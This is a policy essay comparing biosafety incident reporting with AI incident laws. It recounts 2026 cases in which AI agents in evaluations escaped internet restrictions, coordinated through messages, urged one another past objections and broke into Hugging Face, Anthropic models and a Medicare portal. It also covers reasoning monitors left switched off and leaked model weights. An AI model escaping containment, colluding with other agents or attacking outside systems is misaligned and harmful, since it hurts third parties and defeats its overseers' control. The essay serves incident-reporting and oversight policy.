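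Confidential reporting of near misses is a good idea because researchers know far too little about how often safeguards nearly fail. But it overlaps with mandatory reporting. If a fan fails in a BSL-3 laboratory and the backup starts, most people would call this a near miss, yet the institution would have to report it within a day and post the report online. The confidential channel would therefore be most useful for less dangerous work. The promise also binds only NIH, so the select-agent program could still act on the same event.

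### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. Each test used agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to carry out a task. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, began working together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and datasets.

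Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company ran it with fewer safeguards than its products have, so it was a hazardous model variant by any reasonable definition. OpenAI's account gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents |
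| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and going online |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff open an incident and begin repairs; evaluations later resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and contact with each other |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
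| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, as do METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group |

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

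OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded earlier cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. Agents adopted one another's goals, and some dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead.

OpenAI found that most agents already had the answer to the test but wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it. METR likewise concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier, in July, that the models were looking for answers to the test. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

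The other cause was missing safeguards. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but it had not switched this on for these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the safeguards and instructions used in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. These are the company's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that the research model was much more dangerous than most purposes required.

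OpenAI's internal reporting also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. One team had seen the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about it. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, and the repairs held for about three days.

A rule like NIH's for BSL-3 laboratories would have required OpenAI to report the unauthorised internet access of 26 May within 24 hours of noticing it. An outside official might then have asked whether other agents could do the same. Reporting might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's repairs in July did not keep the agents contained either. But somebody would have had to consider the two warnings together six weeks earlier.

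After the discovery, OpenAI stopped the evaluation runs and quarantined the research model's weights. It paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

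OpenAI also introduced a 30-minute deadline for staff to show that one of its most severe monitoring alerts is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is stricter than anything in the biological rules, and it has to be, because AI agents can do a lot of damage in a day.

The public account changed over time. In July, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August, it described the second as an internal-only research model. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes later corrections, including one about the agents' use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that corrections are not a failure of reporting as long as they are dated. That seems right, and a laboratory can likewise update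 its first notice before it submits the full form.

### Anthropic's evaluations and the Medicare portal

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations. The Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations for the incidents, which dated back to April. Software that Mythos 5 had released during one evaluation ran on 15 outside systems.

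Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident. The misconfiguration is closer to a laboratory door that somebody left open than to OpenAI's failure, in which agents got past barriers that were in place.

The Medicare case took longer to reach the authorities. In June, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and the government learned of it in September. That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and it paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the pause to those incidents. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, instead said the pause was triggered by an incident on 20 September, in which an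 agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other work in which its most capable models use tools.

The delays varied a good deal:

| Incident | Event | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| First unauthorised internet access by the same group of models | 26 May | 26 August | 92 days |
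| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | 30 July | Up to three or four months |
| Medicare portal | June | September | About three months |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | 5 days at most |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days after the alert of 19 July, and in August it disclosed the earlier warnings. Most of the delay came before the alert, when the company had either not noticed the problem or not understood it. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten that delay. Developers need monitoring that detects incidents quickly, and staff who know that an odd evaluation result is worth reporting.

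### Leaked and stolen weights

In the Hugging Face case, the agents acted on other people's computers but ran on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's account does not describe any copy of the weights leaving those systems. The company could therefore end the attack by stopping the runs, which would not have worked if the agents had been running elsewhere on a stolen copy.

The record of leaked model weights is shorter. The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights appeared on the forum 4chan in early March 2023, soon after Meta shared them with researchers. Two US senators asked Meta in a letter that June how it had assessed the risk. A month later, Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the leak soon made little difference to what the public could get.

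In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model from the French developer Mistral under another name, and people noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's other models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee at one of its early customers had leaked an old model. The copy carried a watermark. It was also compressed, so a search for the original's hash would have missed it.

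Outright theft has happened too. In October 2022, NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, reported that an intruder had broken into its systems, and its image models then circulated online.

The Mistral leak appears to be the most recent leak of unreleased weights that a major developer has clearly confirmed. In both the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, the developer had deliberately given the weights to outsiders. This supports controlling every transfer, as the select-agent rules do, and the safer option of letting researchers use a model without receiving its weights.

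No leading developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model, but this is only mildly reassuring because companies do not always announce break-ins. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. If someone had entered the offices of a select-agent laboratory but not its freezer room, the case might well have been passed to the FBI, as the trespasser's was in 2024.

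### What the law requires of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. The law defines this as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
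- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The fourth excludes behaviour that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted the theft or escape of model weights as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

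| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select-agent regulations | Immediately, full form within 7 days | CDC or APHIS, and law enforcement for thefts and losses | Annual totals | Included if an agent passed a primary barrier |
| Draft NIH policy | 24 hours, full report within 30 days | NIH | Every report online | Mandatory for some at BSL-3 and BSL-4, otherwise voluntary and confidential |
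| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Mostly excluded |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in New York's financial regulator | Annual report by the office | Mostly excluded |

The rules differ more in what must be reported than in how quickly. A biologist who spills anthrax bacteria outside a biosafety cabinet must report it even if nobody gets sick. Under California's law, a developer that loses control of its model weights generally has to report the loss only if someone gets hurt, when it may be too late to do anything about the copy.

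The Hugging Face attack shows how high the reporting threshold is. OpenAI reported no injuries, and the known damage was probably nowhere near $1 billion, so any duty to report would have to rest on the fourth category. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, and the evaluation was not designed to make them attack OpenAI. But lawyers could argue at length about whether the agents used deception and whether the catastrophic risk was materially greater. To its credit, OpenAI published a detailed report anyway, but the next developer may not.

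The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the biological rules on theft. Its signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Such breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Signing is voluntary, though the underlying EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

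AI rules arguably should not copy the biological thresholds exactly. Large developers run so many agents that a duty to report every attempt to cross a boundary could overwhelm a small government office. NIH's exemption for minor spills suggests requiring a report only when an agent gets past a barrier, and letting developers group repeated cases. Publicity is a harder problem because a report on an agent's break-in, unlike one on a spilled culture, can help criminals repeat the incident by revealing an unfixed flaw. A developer should therefore tell the regulator and the affected company at once, and publish the details after the flaw is fixed.

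A confidential centre for reporting near misses would probably transfer best to AI developers. Several developers were running similar evaluations in the spring of 2026, and an anonymous report in late May that agents had found a way to get online might have led others to check their own barriers.

### Whether the rules cover an internal variant

Select-agent reporting routinely covers research, since most registered laboratories have no product to sell. The American AI laws can also cover a model that its developer never releases. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, whether or not it is released. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it very probably exceeded that threshold.

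A helpful-only version of a frontier model would also count. The small backdoored and misaligned models from the earlier worked example would not, which is reasonable. The biology model is the awkward case. If its developer started from gpt-oss-120b, the total would be far too low. OpenAI gave the training time as 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. At about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the chip's top speed for standard training, that comes to

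2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations,

or less than a tenth of the threshold. Fine-tuning would add very little. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not oblige them to, so the developer could lose a model it had deliberately trained for hazardous biology without having to tell the state.

The exclusion for evaluations sensibly spares researchers from reporting a large model organism that deceives them in a test designed to make it do so. If the same model later deceived staff outside the test, the exclusion would no longer apply, but the developer would have to report the deception only if the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

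SB 53's one other provision on internal models requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The summary could mention a helpful-only checkpoint and how the company stores it. But if somebody stole a copy of that checkpoint the following week, SB 53 would usually not require the company to report the theft until it had led to an injury.
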